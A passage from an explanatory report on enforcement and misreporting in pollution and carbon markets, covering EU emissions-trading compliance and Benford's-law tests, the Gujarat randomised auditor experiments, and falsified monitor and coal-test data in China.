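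Leniency explains only part of the gap. Some court cases were still running, some countries did not publish their fines, and some debtors were bankrupt. Regulators told Calel and colleagues that failing companies sometimes sold their free allowances, then sold the next year's as well before declaring bankruptcy. Often the regulator could only block the account. French law gave companies a warning and an extra month to comply without penalty. A software fault in the French registry also deleted imported allowances, which made compliant companies look non-compliant, so operators may never have owed some of the €13 billion.

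High compliance with little enforcement is known as Harrington's paradox, after an economist who analysed it in 1988. It is a paradox because, under the simple model of deterrence in the first section, violations should be common when regulators seldom collect fines.

One common explanation is that regulators watch past offenders more closely, so companies have a reason beyond the fine to avoid a first offence. This works less well in a carbon market, where every operator faces the same allowance price and gains the same amount by hiding a tonne. In theory, past offenders are therefore no more tempted than anyone else. The law also fixes the fine per tonne, so a regulator can't raise it for a repeat offender.

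Calel and colleagues tested several explanations and found little support for any of them. The size of the fine and the estimated chance of enforcement together explained 12% of the variation in non-compliance. That figure may be too high, because the researchers assumed punishment was certain in countries with no violations and no enforcement, which builds in some of the link they were looking for. Countries that publicly named offenders had lower non-compliance on average. But if fear of bad publicity were the cause, naming should have worked better on companies listed on a stock exchange, or on those headquartered in the same country as the plant, and it did not.

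Low allowance prices may explain part of the paradox. In the simple model, the chance of punishment needed to deter a violation rises with the allowance price, which was below €10 for much of the 2010s. At €10, with a fine of €100, regulators need to punish only about 9% of violations. At the December 2026 price of €84.28, they would need to punish 46%, or slightly fewer because the fine has risen with inflation. If the 16% of fines collected is a rough guide to an offender's chance of paying, enforcement was strong enough to deter violations at prices up to about €19.

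### Looking for false reports with Benford's law

The compliance figures take the emissions reports as given. To look for misreporting, Calel and colleagues examined the first digits of the reported totals. Many sets of figures that range from very small to very large follow Benford's law, under which the share of figures beginning with the digit d is:

Share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of figures, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in only 4.6%. A plant's emissions must double to go from 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes but grow by only 11% to go from 90,000 to 100,000, so a first digit of 1 covers a much wider proportional range than a 9. People who invent figures tend not to reproduce this pattern.

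The EU reports closely follow Benford's law. About 29.5% of the totals began with 1, and the average gap between actual and predicted shares was 0.13 percentage points. The gap was 0.4 points for installations that were short of allowances and 0.2 points for those with allowances to spare. This difference would be expected if some operators under-reported emissions to avoid buying allowances. But the gap is not statistically significant for either group, as the test statistics of 11.4 and 3.8 are below 15.5, the usual threshold with nine digits.

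A more specific sign of misreporting appeared in 2008, when the fine for missing allowances rose from €40 to €100. An operator short of allowances can either fail to surrender them, which is immediately visible in the registry, or report fewer tonnes than it emitted. The higher fine made false reporting more attractive by comparison. Calel and colleagues split the installations at 50,000 tonnes a year, because smaller ones are allowed to use less accurate measurements and so have more room to cheat. From 2008, deviations from Benford's law rose slightly among the small installations and fell among the large ones.

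The timing fits the theory, but governments also handed out fewer allowances in 2008, which raised the price and the reward for cheating. The financial crisis also cut industrial output, which can change the first digits of emissions totals without any dishonesty. For example, plants that emit between 10,000 and 50,000 tonnes all have totals beginning with 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the share starting with each digit changes as plants move up or down within that range.

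The test can therefore point to groups of reports that deserve a closer look, but it can't identify a dishonest operator or the method of cheating. Passing the test is weak evidence of honesty. If every operator understated its emissions by 5%, the totals would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the figures by the same number doesn't change the pattern.

### Countries where the regulator could appoint the verifier

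Most operators in the EU system chose their own verifiers, but seven national regulators could appoint them, according to the draft. To test whether client-pays auditing made a difference, the draft compares the two groups of countries, and their non-compliance rates were much the same. That comparison is not very informative, since a stricter verifier would mainly change the operator's reported emissions, not its willingness to surrender allowances for them.

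Calel and colleagues therefore borrowed a second test from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors reported pollution more truthfully when researchers assigned them to plants. Dishonest reports there clustered just below the legal pollution limit. EU plants have no individual limit, so Calel and colleagues used each plant's number of free allowances instead. They subtracted the free allowances from the verified emissions, sorted the results into bands, and estimated how the share of plants in each band changed when a country switched between weaker and stronger oversight. If appointed verifiers were stricter, fewer plants should have reported totals just below their free allowances, and more just above.

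The estimates for appointed verifiers were slightly in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. The published article also reports no strong causal evidence that appointing verifiers worked.

This null result is weak evidence against cheating, mainly because an EU operator has little reason to aim for the point where its reported emissions equal its free allowances. Suppose a plant has 100,000 free allowances and emits 120,000 tonnes. If a lenient verifier lets it report 115,000, it saves 5,000 allowances, but the reported figure is still well above its free allocation, so the test would not detect the cheating. A plant that emits less than its free allocation also gains from every tonne it hides, because it can sell the allowances it keeps. Cheating with a lenient verifier's help could therefore be widespread without any clustering.

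The data have other limits. Countries were not assigned their rules at random, and estimates based on changes within each country draw only on the countries that changed their rules. The dataset records whether a regulator had the power to appoint verifiers, not whether it used that power. It also shows regulators having this power in 35% of country-years but in only seven of 31 countries (about 23%), which is hard to reconcile unless many observations are missing. The EU comparison therefore gives little reason to doubt the result of the randomised trial in Gujarat, but it doesn't confirm it either.

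Site inspections were the only form of oversight with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. But the researchers tested three forms, and at a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce at least one such result about one time in seven. They warn against reading much into the finding.

### Checks and penalties in 2024

The European Commission's figures for 2024 show how rarely the authorities take formal action:

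| Action in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Accredited verifiers for installations | 94 |
| Verifiers suspended | 1 (in Romania) |
| Accreditations withdrawn | 0 |
| Verifiers whose range of industries was reduced | 2 |
| Complaints about verifiers | 45 |
| Verified reports rejected for breaking the rules | 14 |
| Verified reports rejected for other reasons | 23 |
| Installations fined for missing allowances | 31 |

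The system had about 8,700 installations. Authorities rejected roughly one verified report in 235 and fined one installation in 280. The same tables do not show how often an authority replaced a report with its own conservative estimate.

France accounts for 30 of the 37 rejected reports, and the other seven came from Poland, Lithuania and Belgium. Authorities differ in how closely they check reports and in what they record as a rejection, so it is unlikely that French operators and verifiers are that much worse than those elsewhere. Sweden analysed 5% of its reports in detail, Belgium 10% and Germany 27%. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Portugal analysed all of theirs and rejected none. This is some evidence that serious errors are rare there, although an authority can also have an error corrected without rejecting the report.

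Complaints about verifiers and breaches of the rules by them are just as unevenly spread across countries. All 45 complaints came from Spain, Denmark, Germany and Romania. Five countries recorded a total of 50 breaches, 40 of them in Croatia and Finland. Germany, which has the most accredited verifiers of any country (17), recorded no breaches.

In the previous section's example, a verifier with 50 equal clients would profit from leniency if its chance of losing accreditation for a year was below 2%. One of the 94 verifiers, about 1%, was suspended, and none had its accreditation withdrawn. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 2% applies to a verifier that has approved a doubtful report, and nobody knows how many have. Still, a verifier judging only by the official record would have little reason to fear sanctions.

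### Why the reports may be fairly honest anyway

If sanctions are rare and most reports are still close to accurate, the most likely reason is that plants buy their fuel from suppliers who invoice them for it. A coal or gas supplier wants to be paid for every tonne or cubic metre, so it has no interest in understating the amount, as the operator might. An operator that wants to hide 10% of its fuel must also falsify its accounts or persuade the supplier to help. Stock changes and laboratory results are easier to manipulate, but usually only by smaller amounts.

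Authorities can also compare a report with other records, and an operator can't be sure which ones they will use. In 2024, 18 countries told the European Commission that they had cross-checked at least some installations' reports against data other than free allocations, and 12 of them did so for every report.

For much of the system's history, operators also had little to gain from cheating. Between 2005 and 2020, they emitted 29.5 billion tonnes, while governments issued 29.6 billion allowances and operators could use another 1.6 billion offset credits. Many plants received most of their allowances free. Under-reporting by a tonne still left them an extra allowance to sell, but many smaller companies hardly traded and may not have thought of a spare allowance as money. At €10 an allowance, the heating plant would have saved less than €10,000 a year by under-reporting its emissions by 1%,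 which hardly justified the risk of prosecution. At the December 2026 price, the same under-reporting would save about €81,000.

Free allowances still covered about 48% of installations' emissions in 2024, but allowance prices have risen sharply. The average auction price was €80.18 in 2022 and €83.60 in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)538* (2024). The data in Calel and colleagues' draft end in 2020, before higher prices gave operators such a strong reason to cheat.

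## The Gujarat experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor, 2009 to 2025

The EU's compliance data contain few independent measurements that could show whether a verifier was too lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers collected such measurements by sending a second team to plants soon after the auditors left. At half the plants, they also changed who chose and paid the auditor.

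### How client-pays auditing biases results

Leniency helps an auditor keep its clients, and a reputation for it can attract new ones. Price competition adds to the problem, because an auditor who agrees on a clean report with the plant beforehand can skip the measurements and charge less than one who takes them.

Auditors may also favour their clients without meaning to. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argue that even honest people cannot judge a company impartially when it hires and pays them and can dismiss them.

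*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements were consistent with their public statements, so they apparently believed what they said. An earlier article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that stricter accounting standards would not solve the problem, because even slight ambiguity is enough to produce bias. According to a summary by Martin, an accountant, they also thought that requiring auditors to disclose conflicts of interest could make the bias worse.

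The remedy depends on whether a false report results from fraud or unconscious bias. The threat of punishment can deter an auditor who knows a report is false, but it may have little effect on one who believes the report is true.

### Gujarat's audits before the reform

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

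The system had strong safeguards on paper. The Board recertified audit teams every two years and could withdraw certification for inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

Low audit prices suggested that the safeguards were failing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the required readings.

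The Board considered the reports too unreliable to use. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the Board did nothing with them. In 2010 the court refused and told the Board to act on the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### Four changes at half of the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

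| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per plant | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor's readings | Very few | Unannounced re-measurement of a random 20% |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

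Staff from engineering colleges carried out the re-measurements, which the researchers called back-checks. The staff measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges could not audit plants in this category, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000.

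### False reports just below the limit

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the particulate limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded it.

Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
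|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not show the same cluster below the limit, so it did not come from plants cutting their pollution only as far as the law required. Auditors even overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, presumably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. In the reformed system, the share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. The 29% figure may not be exact for all plants, because the researchers prioritized plants whose auditors also worked in the reformed system.

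Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Over the two years, a reading from a plant in the reformed system was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than a reading the same firm took under the ordinary rules. The reform therefore changed how existing firms behaved, and did not merely attract more honest ones.

In a given year, roughly 30% of plants avoided the audit and filed no report. The reform did not significantly change that share.

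### Cleaner plants, mainly among the worst polluters

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

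The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. This fits the way the Board punished violations, which left plants slightly over the limit with little to fear from an honest audit. The Board threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

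Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant.

### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not expect clear results from testing each change separately.

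The experiment provided some evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy, which began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. There was no similar jump in the ordinary group. The timing suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed then too.

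Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks improve reporting. Auditors in the ordinary system reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants, even though the back-check did not affect their pay.

Each part of the package would probably be weaker alone. If plants still choose their auditors, a fixed fee does not stop them from looking for a lenient one. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. A randomly assigned auditor may still invent figures if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring. The comparison of EU countries found no clear effect of letting regulators appoint verifiers, but it covered only that one part of the package.

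### What Gujarat adopted

The Board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's approval and did not take effect until January 2015. Since March 2015, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, and the plants pay a fixed fee.

The statewide scheme did not adopt back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, one of the study's funders, reports that officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending a second team to the plants. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or resistance from auditors. Because back-checks were the only part of the package that directly detects a false reading, the experiment's 80% fall in false reports is not a reliable guide to the statewide scheme's results.

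The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but had not adopted them by 2019. India's environment ministry issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025, according to the legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (Law and Other Things). The rules provide for random assignment of registered auditors (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India will also need repeat audits by regulators and a central or pooled fund for fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

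### The Surat market

From 2019 some of the same researchers tested a system in Surat that calculated what a plant owed without relying on visiting auditors. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, the world's first emissions market for particulates. The Board required 318 large plants that burned solid fuel, mostly coal, to install continuous monitors (CEMS). It randomly assigned 162 of them to the market and kept the other 156 under the ordinary limits on concentration.

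The Board capped the market's total emissions at 280 tons a month and later lowered the cap to 170. It gave plants 80% of the allowances free and sold the rest. Each allowance covered one kilogram, and market prices ranged from 5 to 16 rupees. A plant without enough allowances paid 200 rupees for each uncovered kilogram out of a deposit it had made in advance.

The Board enforced this rule from the start. In the first trading period, one plant was 3,260 allowances short and had not paid its deposit. The Board closed it for two weeks and collected 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the allowances would have cost.

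Missing readings also cost the plants money, because the Board replaced them with estimates that became more unfavourable as more data went missing, as in the US sulphur market. Plants in the market reported more of their data than plants outside it, though the gap later narrowed.

The rule caused trouble after the Covid-19 lockdown, when many plants had not reopened but still received high estimates. The Board accepted their complaints and gave them extra allowances. Without this correction, 37 plants would have broken the rules in that period.

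Over ten trading periods, plants held enough allowances 99% of the time, or 97% without the correction. Before the market opened, only 66% of the same plants met the ordinary concentration limits. The improvement is large, although the two rates measure compliance with different rules.

Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market reduced emissions by 20–30%. They did not use the Board's punitive estimates, because the plants outside the market had more missing data and would have looked dirtier than they were. The 20–30% range treats the logarithmic results as percentages, and an exact conversion gives about 16–27%. Part of the effect came from a cap that turned out to be stricter than the ordinary rules, so the estimate does not measure the benefit of trading alone.

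To isolate that benefit, the researchers used 8,433 bids to estimate each plant's cost of cutting pollution. They calculated that trading lowered running costs by 11% for the same total emissions. Monitoring cost about $5,000 per plant each year, far more than a typical plant saved, so the case for the market depends on better health. For a 30% cut in emissions, they value the longer lives at no less than 25 times the cost.

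An earlier randomised trial found that installing CEMS without changing the rules had no effect on emissions. Indian law did not let the Board penalise a plant on the basis of CEMS readings alone, so a bad reading had few consequences. The 2013 study also suggests that better information reduced pollution when the regulator was able and willing to act on it, since the plants that cut their pollution were the ones that had most to fear from the Board.

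Two features of the Surat study call for some caution. The four economists helped to design the market and sat on its oversight committee, although random assignment limited their influence over the comparison. The emissions data came from instruments at the plants, and plants in the market had more to gain from tampering than plants outside it. If any plant in the market made its monitors read low, the study would have counted the lower readings as a reduction in emissions.

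The Board brought the remaining Surat plants into the market in 2022 and opened another in Ahmedabad in 2023.

### From measurements to judgements

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two teams could measure the same chimney and expect similar results. Pollution changes from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the back-checks is probably not reporting honestly.

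A judgement is harder to check, because a second auditor's opinion may be no better than the first's. Two auditors might disagree, for example, about whether a company would have built a dam without income from offset credits. Paying auditors for agreement could do harm, because they would earn most by predicting what a colleague would say, and an auditor who noticed something unusual would have a reason to keep quiet.

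Random assignment and central payment should be easier to transfer to AI evaluation. They make auditors less dependent on their clients, and that dependence encourages both deliberate leniency and unconscious bias. The Gujarat results cannot confirm that this would work for judgements, because most of the false reports there seem to have contained invented or altered readings, not sincere mistakes.

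Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all doing fairly standard work. In a field with three or four audit firms, a company could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Duflo and colleagues add that assigning auditors for several years may be better where they need time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing.

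They also mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something the auditor ought to notice, then checks whether the report mentions it. For example, an offset authority could send an auditor an invented dam project with a falsified electricity forecast. The authority would not need a second opinion to know the right answer, because it had created the error, but it would learn only whether the auditor could find the kinds of error it had thought to plant.

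## Automatic monitors and falsified data in China, 2013 to 2026

Gujarat's auditors could invent readings because they took and recorded the measurements themselves. A monitor that sends its readings straight to the authorities should make this much harder. China tried this nationwide from 2013, when the central government began connecting air-quality stations to a national network. At the end of that year, it also began requiring 14,410 companies to upload hourly readings from their chimneys to public websites.

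### Suspicious gaps before automation

Under the old system, city governments collected air-quality data and reported a daily average to the central government, which used the figures to grade them. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the city's air pollution index stayed within 100. Between 2006 and 2010, a city earned the full 20 points for air quality if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. Between those limits, the score depended on the share of blue-sky days, p:

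Score = 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

Each extra blue-sky day a year added about a tenth of a point to a city's grade. These grades affected officials' chances of promotion, so an official whose city had just missed the blue-sky cut-off had a reason to lower that day's pollution figure slightly.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of this in confidential daily data from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. They focused on PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, which caused about three-quarters of the days that failed. No city can control its air precisely enough to land just below a particular value, so if cities reported honestly, days slightly above the cut-off should have been about as common as days slightly below it. Days just below were significantly more common in 61 cities, compared with about six expected by chance.

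Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide rarely determined whether a day counted, and their figures showed no such gap. Suspicious reports were also more likely on clear days with little wind, when residents had less reason to doubt a good result.

Some cities closed factories temporarily to gain blue-sky days, but this would lower pollution generally and should not leave a sharp gap at one value. The test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading. Officials could also manipulate the data without inventing numbers, because the rules accepted a daily particle average based on only 12 hours of data. A city could discard its worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

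### The jump on the day of automation

A second group of researchers, including one of the economists behind the Gujarat experiments, measured how much the old figures had understated pollution. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) used the exact date on which each of 123 cities joined the national network. The cities kept their existing PM10 instruments, but hourly readings from the 654 stations now went to the central government and the public in real time, and software raised an alert if neighbouring stations disagreed. A daily average also needed at least 20 hours of data.

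Reported pollution jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation, on the day a city joined the automated system. This should not have happened if the earlier reports had been accurate. Satellite readings and monitors at US consulates showed no jump, so the air had not become dirtier. The stricter rule on hours of data did not explain the rise either. Reported levels were still higher up to a year later.

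The jump averaged 28 micrograms in cities that had to join by January 2013 and 65 in those that had another year. Of 74 cities with enough data to examine separately, 33 showed a statistically significant rise, and the estimated rise exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 cities. Greenstone and colleagues also used satellite and weather data to estimate what the stations should have reported before automation. These estimates were on average 29% higher than the official figures.

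Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, but the other study found that reported pollution jumped more in poorer cities when monitoring was automated. The gap test detects small adjustments near a threshold, whereas the jump measures the whole understatement. Richer cities may have lowered their readings slightly on borderline days, while poorer ones lowered theirs by more and on many days. This is a guess, since the studies also cover different years.

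### Interference with stations in Xi'an

Once officials could no longer edit the figures, some interfered with the air that reached the instruments. The best-documented case comes from Xi'an, a city in central China. InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law, summarises the judgment.

In February 2016, one of the city's 13 nationally controlled stations moved to a university roof. The environment ministry had hired an outside company to maintain the station, and local officials had no right to enter. One defendant used the move to obtain a key and memorise the password to the monitors. He and others repeatedly obstructed the sampling equipment, and two of them deleted surveillance footage.

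On the evening of 5 March, the station's PM10 reading fell from 361 to 213 in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures in an audit that day, but the interference continued until June, according to the judgment. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police arrested five local environmental officials only in late October.

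In June 2017 a court sentenced the five defendants in this case to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system. One of them argued that he had merely tolerated the tampering, but the court found that he had known about it and asked for a lower pollution index, and sentenced him to 19 months. Reuters (2017) reported that seven people were convicted in all, including two heads of district environmental offices. The ministry had complained the year before that local governments "act as both player and referee" in monitoring emissions.

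The central government could detect the fraud because it had readings from other monitoring stations in the same city. It could not check a power station's chimney this way, because no nearby monitor should give the same reading.

In December 2016, China's top court and prosecutor's office made tampering with pollution monitors a crime, but the practice continued. *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (Li, 2018) describes later interference at stations in Jiangxi and Henan provinces, including an incident with a water truck. The ministry admitted that the repeated attempts pointed to a lack of effective punishments.

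### Chimney readings compared with satellite data

Power companies had their own reasons to falsify readings. On 1 July 2014, China halved the limit on sulphur dioxide in the exhaust of existing coal plants, from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre. In "key regions", which are heavily polluted and densely populated, the new limit was 50.

In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) examined continuous monitoring (CEMS) data from 256 plants in three provinces and Shanghai. They checked these data against NASA satellite readings for 35 fairly isolated plants, each of which made up at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres of it. They then compared sulphur dioxide before and after the deadline for meeting the tighter standards, allowing for the season and, in the satellite data, the weather. The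 table converts their logarithmic estimates into percentages.

| Region | New limit | Change in chimney readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 mg/m³ | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 mg/m³ | −40% | No measurable change |

Satellite data should normally show a smaller fall than the plants' monitors, because a satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby. Among plants with at least 70% of local capacity, both measures fell by about 24% outside the key regions. This agreement makes it harder to attribute the mismatch in the key regions to a weakness of the satellite method.

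Readings taken after gaps in the plants' data added to the suspicion. Some plants had gaps, lasting 19 days on average, during which they reported that their pollution controls were not working properly. In the key regions, reported compliance improved substantially after these gaps, but elsewhere the readings hardly changed. The plants might have repaired their equipment during the gaps, or they might have adjusted the monitors.

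Karplus and colleagues call the evidence suggestive of misreporting, which seems right. The result for key regions rests on 190 monthly observations, probably from only about seven plants, and its margin of error allows a real fall of up to about 17%. Plants could also have shifted production to dirtier boilers without monitors, in which case every reading could have been correct. Karplus and colleagues did rule out one other explanation, since sulphur concentrations at nearby factories outside the power industry did not rise significantly.

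Not all plants falsified their data. After the deadline, plants in the key regions reported meeting the new limit in only about half of their hours, which means many were reporting their own violations. They may have judged this safer than cheating, although the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit.

### Forged coal tests in the carbon market

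China's national carbon market opened in July 2021, starting with power companies, which produce about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide. They generally calculated their emissions from the amount of coal they burned and its carbon content, so the results depended more on coal samples and laboratory reports than on instruments in the chimney.

In the first well-known fraud case, Ordos High-Tech Materials, a company in Inner Mongolia, gave a verifier tampered emissions reports. According to Chen and Li's *Regulating Emissions Data Quality, Cost, and Intergovernmental Relations*, the local authority ordered the company to recheck all the tested items and give the verifier accurate data. The published account mentions no fine. The maximum fine at the time was 30,000 yuan, or about $4,200. A company that failed to correct its violation could also receive fewer free allowances the following year.

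From October to December 2021, the environment ministry sent 31 teams around the country to check coal samples, laboratory tests and reports. In March 2022 it named four firms that had worked for power companies or checked their data. S&P Global (2022) sets out the accusations:

| Firm | Ministry's accusations |
|---|---|
| Zhongtan Nengtou | Altered test reports, including those for the Ordos company, and advised clients to submit fake coal samples |
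| SinoCarbon | Ignored obvious signs of fraud; the people who signed reports had not done the verification |
| Qingdao Xinuo | Mainly walked around sites taking photographs; claimed to have checked original records that did not exist |
| Liaoning Dongmei | Issued monthly carbon test reports with false dates for samples submitted together |

Zhongtan Nengtou promised in its contracts to turn a client's allowance losses into profits. SinoCarbon said Covid-19 quarantine rules had hampered its work and that companies had deceived it with false documents. The other three firms did not respond to S&P Global's questions.

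Client-pays auditing does not easily explain the verifiers' failures. Under the 2021 national guidelines, provincial authorities organised verification and could hire private firms to do it, but those firms could not also advise large emitters on their emissions. These rules removed much of the conflict of interest found in the EU system, yet the ministry still accused two verifiers of treating their work as a formality. Unlike the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, the Chinese verifiers apparently faced no back-checks until the ministry's teams arrived.

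### How a high default can reward a forged test

A plant without valid tests of its coal's carbon content had to use a default value that was higher than the actual figure for most coal. As in the US sulphur market, the default gave operators a reason to measure, but it also made a laboratory report very valuable.

Suppose a plant emits 1 million tonnes a year, but the default would put its emissions at 1.25 million. Valid tests would save the operator 250,000 allowances. An operator that has thrown away its coal samples can't obtain valid tests, but a convincing forgery would save it just as many. Under the old rules, the maximum fine came to 0.12 yuan per allowance saved.

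The ministry described a similar case. In the market's first compliance period, companies had to cover their emissions from 2019 and 2020, before trading began. Zhongtan Nengtou allegedly knew that some clients had not kept monthly samples from those years and told them to prepare substitutes. The forged result in the example might have been nearer the truth than the default, but the regulator could not have distinguished it from a forged result of 900,000 tonnes.

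A high default therefore works only if the evidence that replaces it is hard to fake. American officials could attend the tests of a plant's monitors, but a laboratory that receives a bag of coal months later has no proof of where the coal came from.

Automation limits discretion only over the steps it covers. People still choose the samples, calibrate the instruments and control the software that turns signals into reported figures. In Xi'an, the instruments measured whatever air reached them, and a laboratory can correctly analyse coal that the client never burned. The Chinese cases mainly document fraud in sampling and laboratory records. The evidence on calibration is thinner, although early research cited by Karplus and colleagues found that local regulators were not sufficiently involved in the initial testing of chimney monitors. The best-known case of cheating through software, Volkswagen's,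 occurred outside China.

### Heavier penalties and monthly records

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation for the carbon market that took effect on 1 May 2024. Until then, the market had operated under lower-ranking ministry rules, which the ministry said made it hard to ensure data quality and punish illegal acts, according to the South China Morning Post's *China strengthens state control on carbon emissions trading*.

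A large emitter that surrenders too few allowances now pays a fine of five to ten times the recent market price for each missing allowance. Under the simple model in the first section, even a fine of five times the price deters violations if the authorities punish at least 17% of them. Dialogue Earth's *China issues huge carbon market fine* reports a penalty of 424 million yuan, about $59 million, for a company in Ningxia that did not cover its 2023 emissions. It was the market's largest penalty to date and more than 14,000 times the old maximum.

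That company had failed to surrender allowances, which the authorities can see in the registry, so the fine is little evidence that they can detect false reports. As in the EU in 2008, a heavier fine for an open shortfall also makes a false report more tempting unless the penalty for fraud rises as well. The new regulation punishes fraudulent understatement much more severely than before, according to Asia Financial.

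The other main change was to collect evidence sooner. Power companies must now upload their data and supporting documents within 40 days of the end of each month, which leaves them less time to assemble a favorable set of coal tests at the end of the year. Local officials review the files before sending them to the ministry, which does its own spot checks.

重庆市生态环境局's *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*, a notice from Chongqing's environment bureau, covers 32 power companies. In 2024, district officials found 65 problems and returned files 35 times. The city's technical reviewers found another 286 problems, mostly missing documents or documents that did not support the reported figures, and returned files 203 times. Two companies had files returned 14 times each.

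An earlier notice from 重庆市生态环境局, *关于2024年1—2月纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*, reported 76 of these problems in January and February. If all 32 companies filed every month, the two levels of review found about 1.2 problems per filing in those months and 0.9 during the rest of the year. Companies may have learned to prepare better files, but they were not necessarily reporting more honestly. The reviewers compare figures with documents, so a complete set of forged documents could still pass.

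The Chongqing figures come from the authorities' own checks in one city. They do not measure the gap between reported and actual carbon dioxide emissions, whereas the satellite comparison tried to measure that gap for sulphur dioxide. Inspectors could test the reported carbon dioxide figures more directly by collecting coal samples themselves and repeating the analysis.

The market is also spreading to industries that may be harder to check. Sxcoal's *China tightens carbon market rules, cuts free quotas for power sector* describes a draft plan to include steel, cement and aluminium smelting from 2026. Companies in these industries would receive free allowances in proportion to their output, so they could also gain by overstating production. In March 2021, four steel producers in the northern city of Tangshan faced charges of omitting and falsifying data to evade required emissions cuts.

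## Verified carbon credits that overstated their benefit, 2019 to 2026

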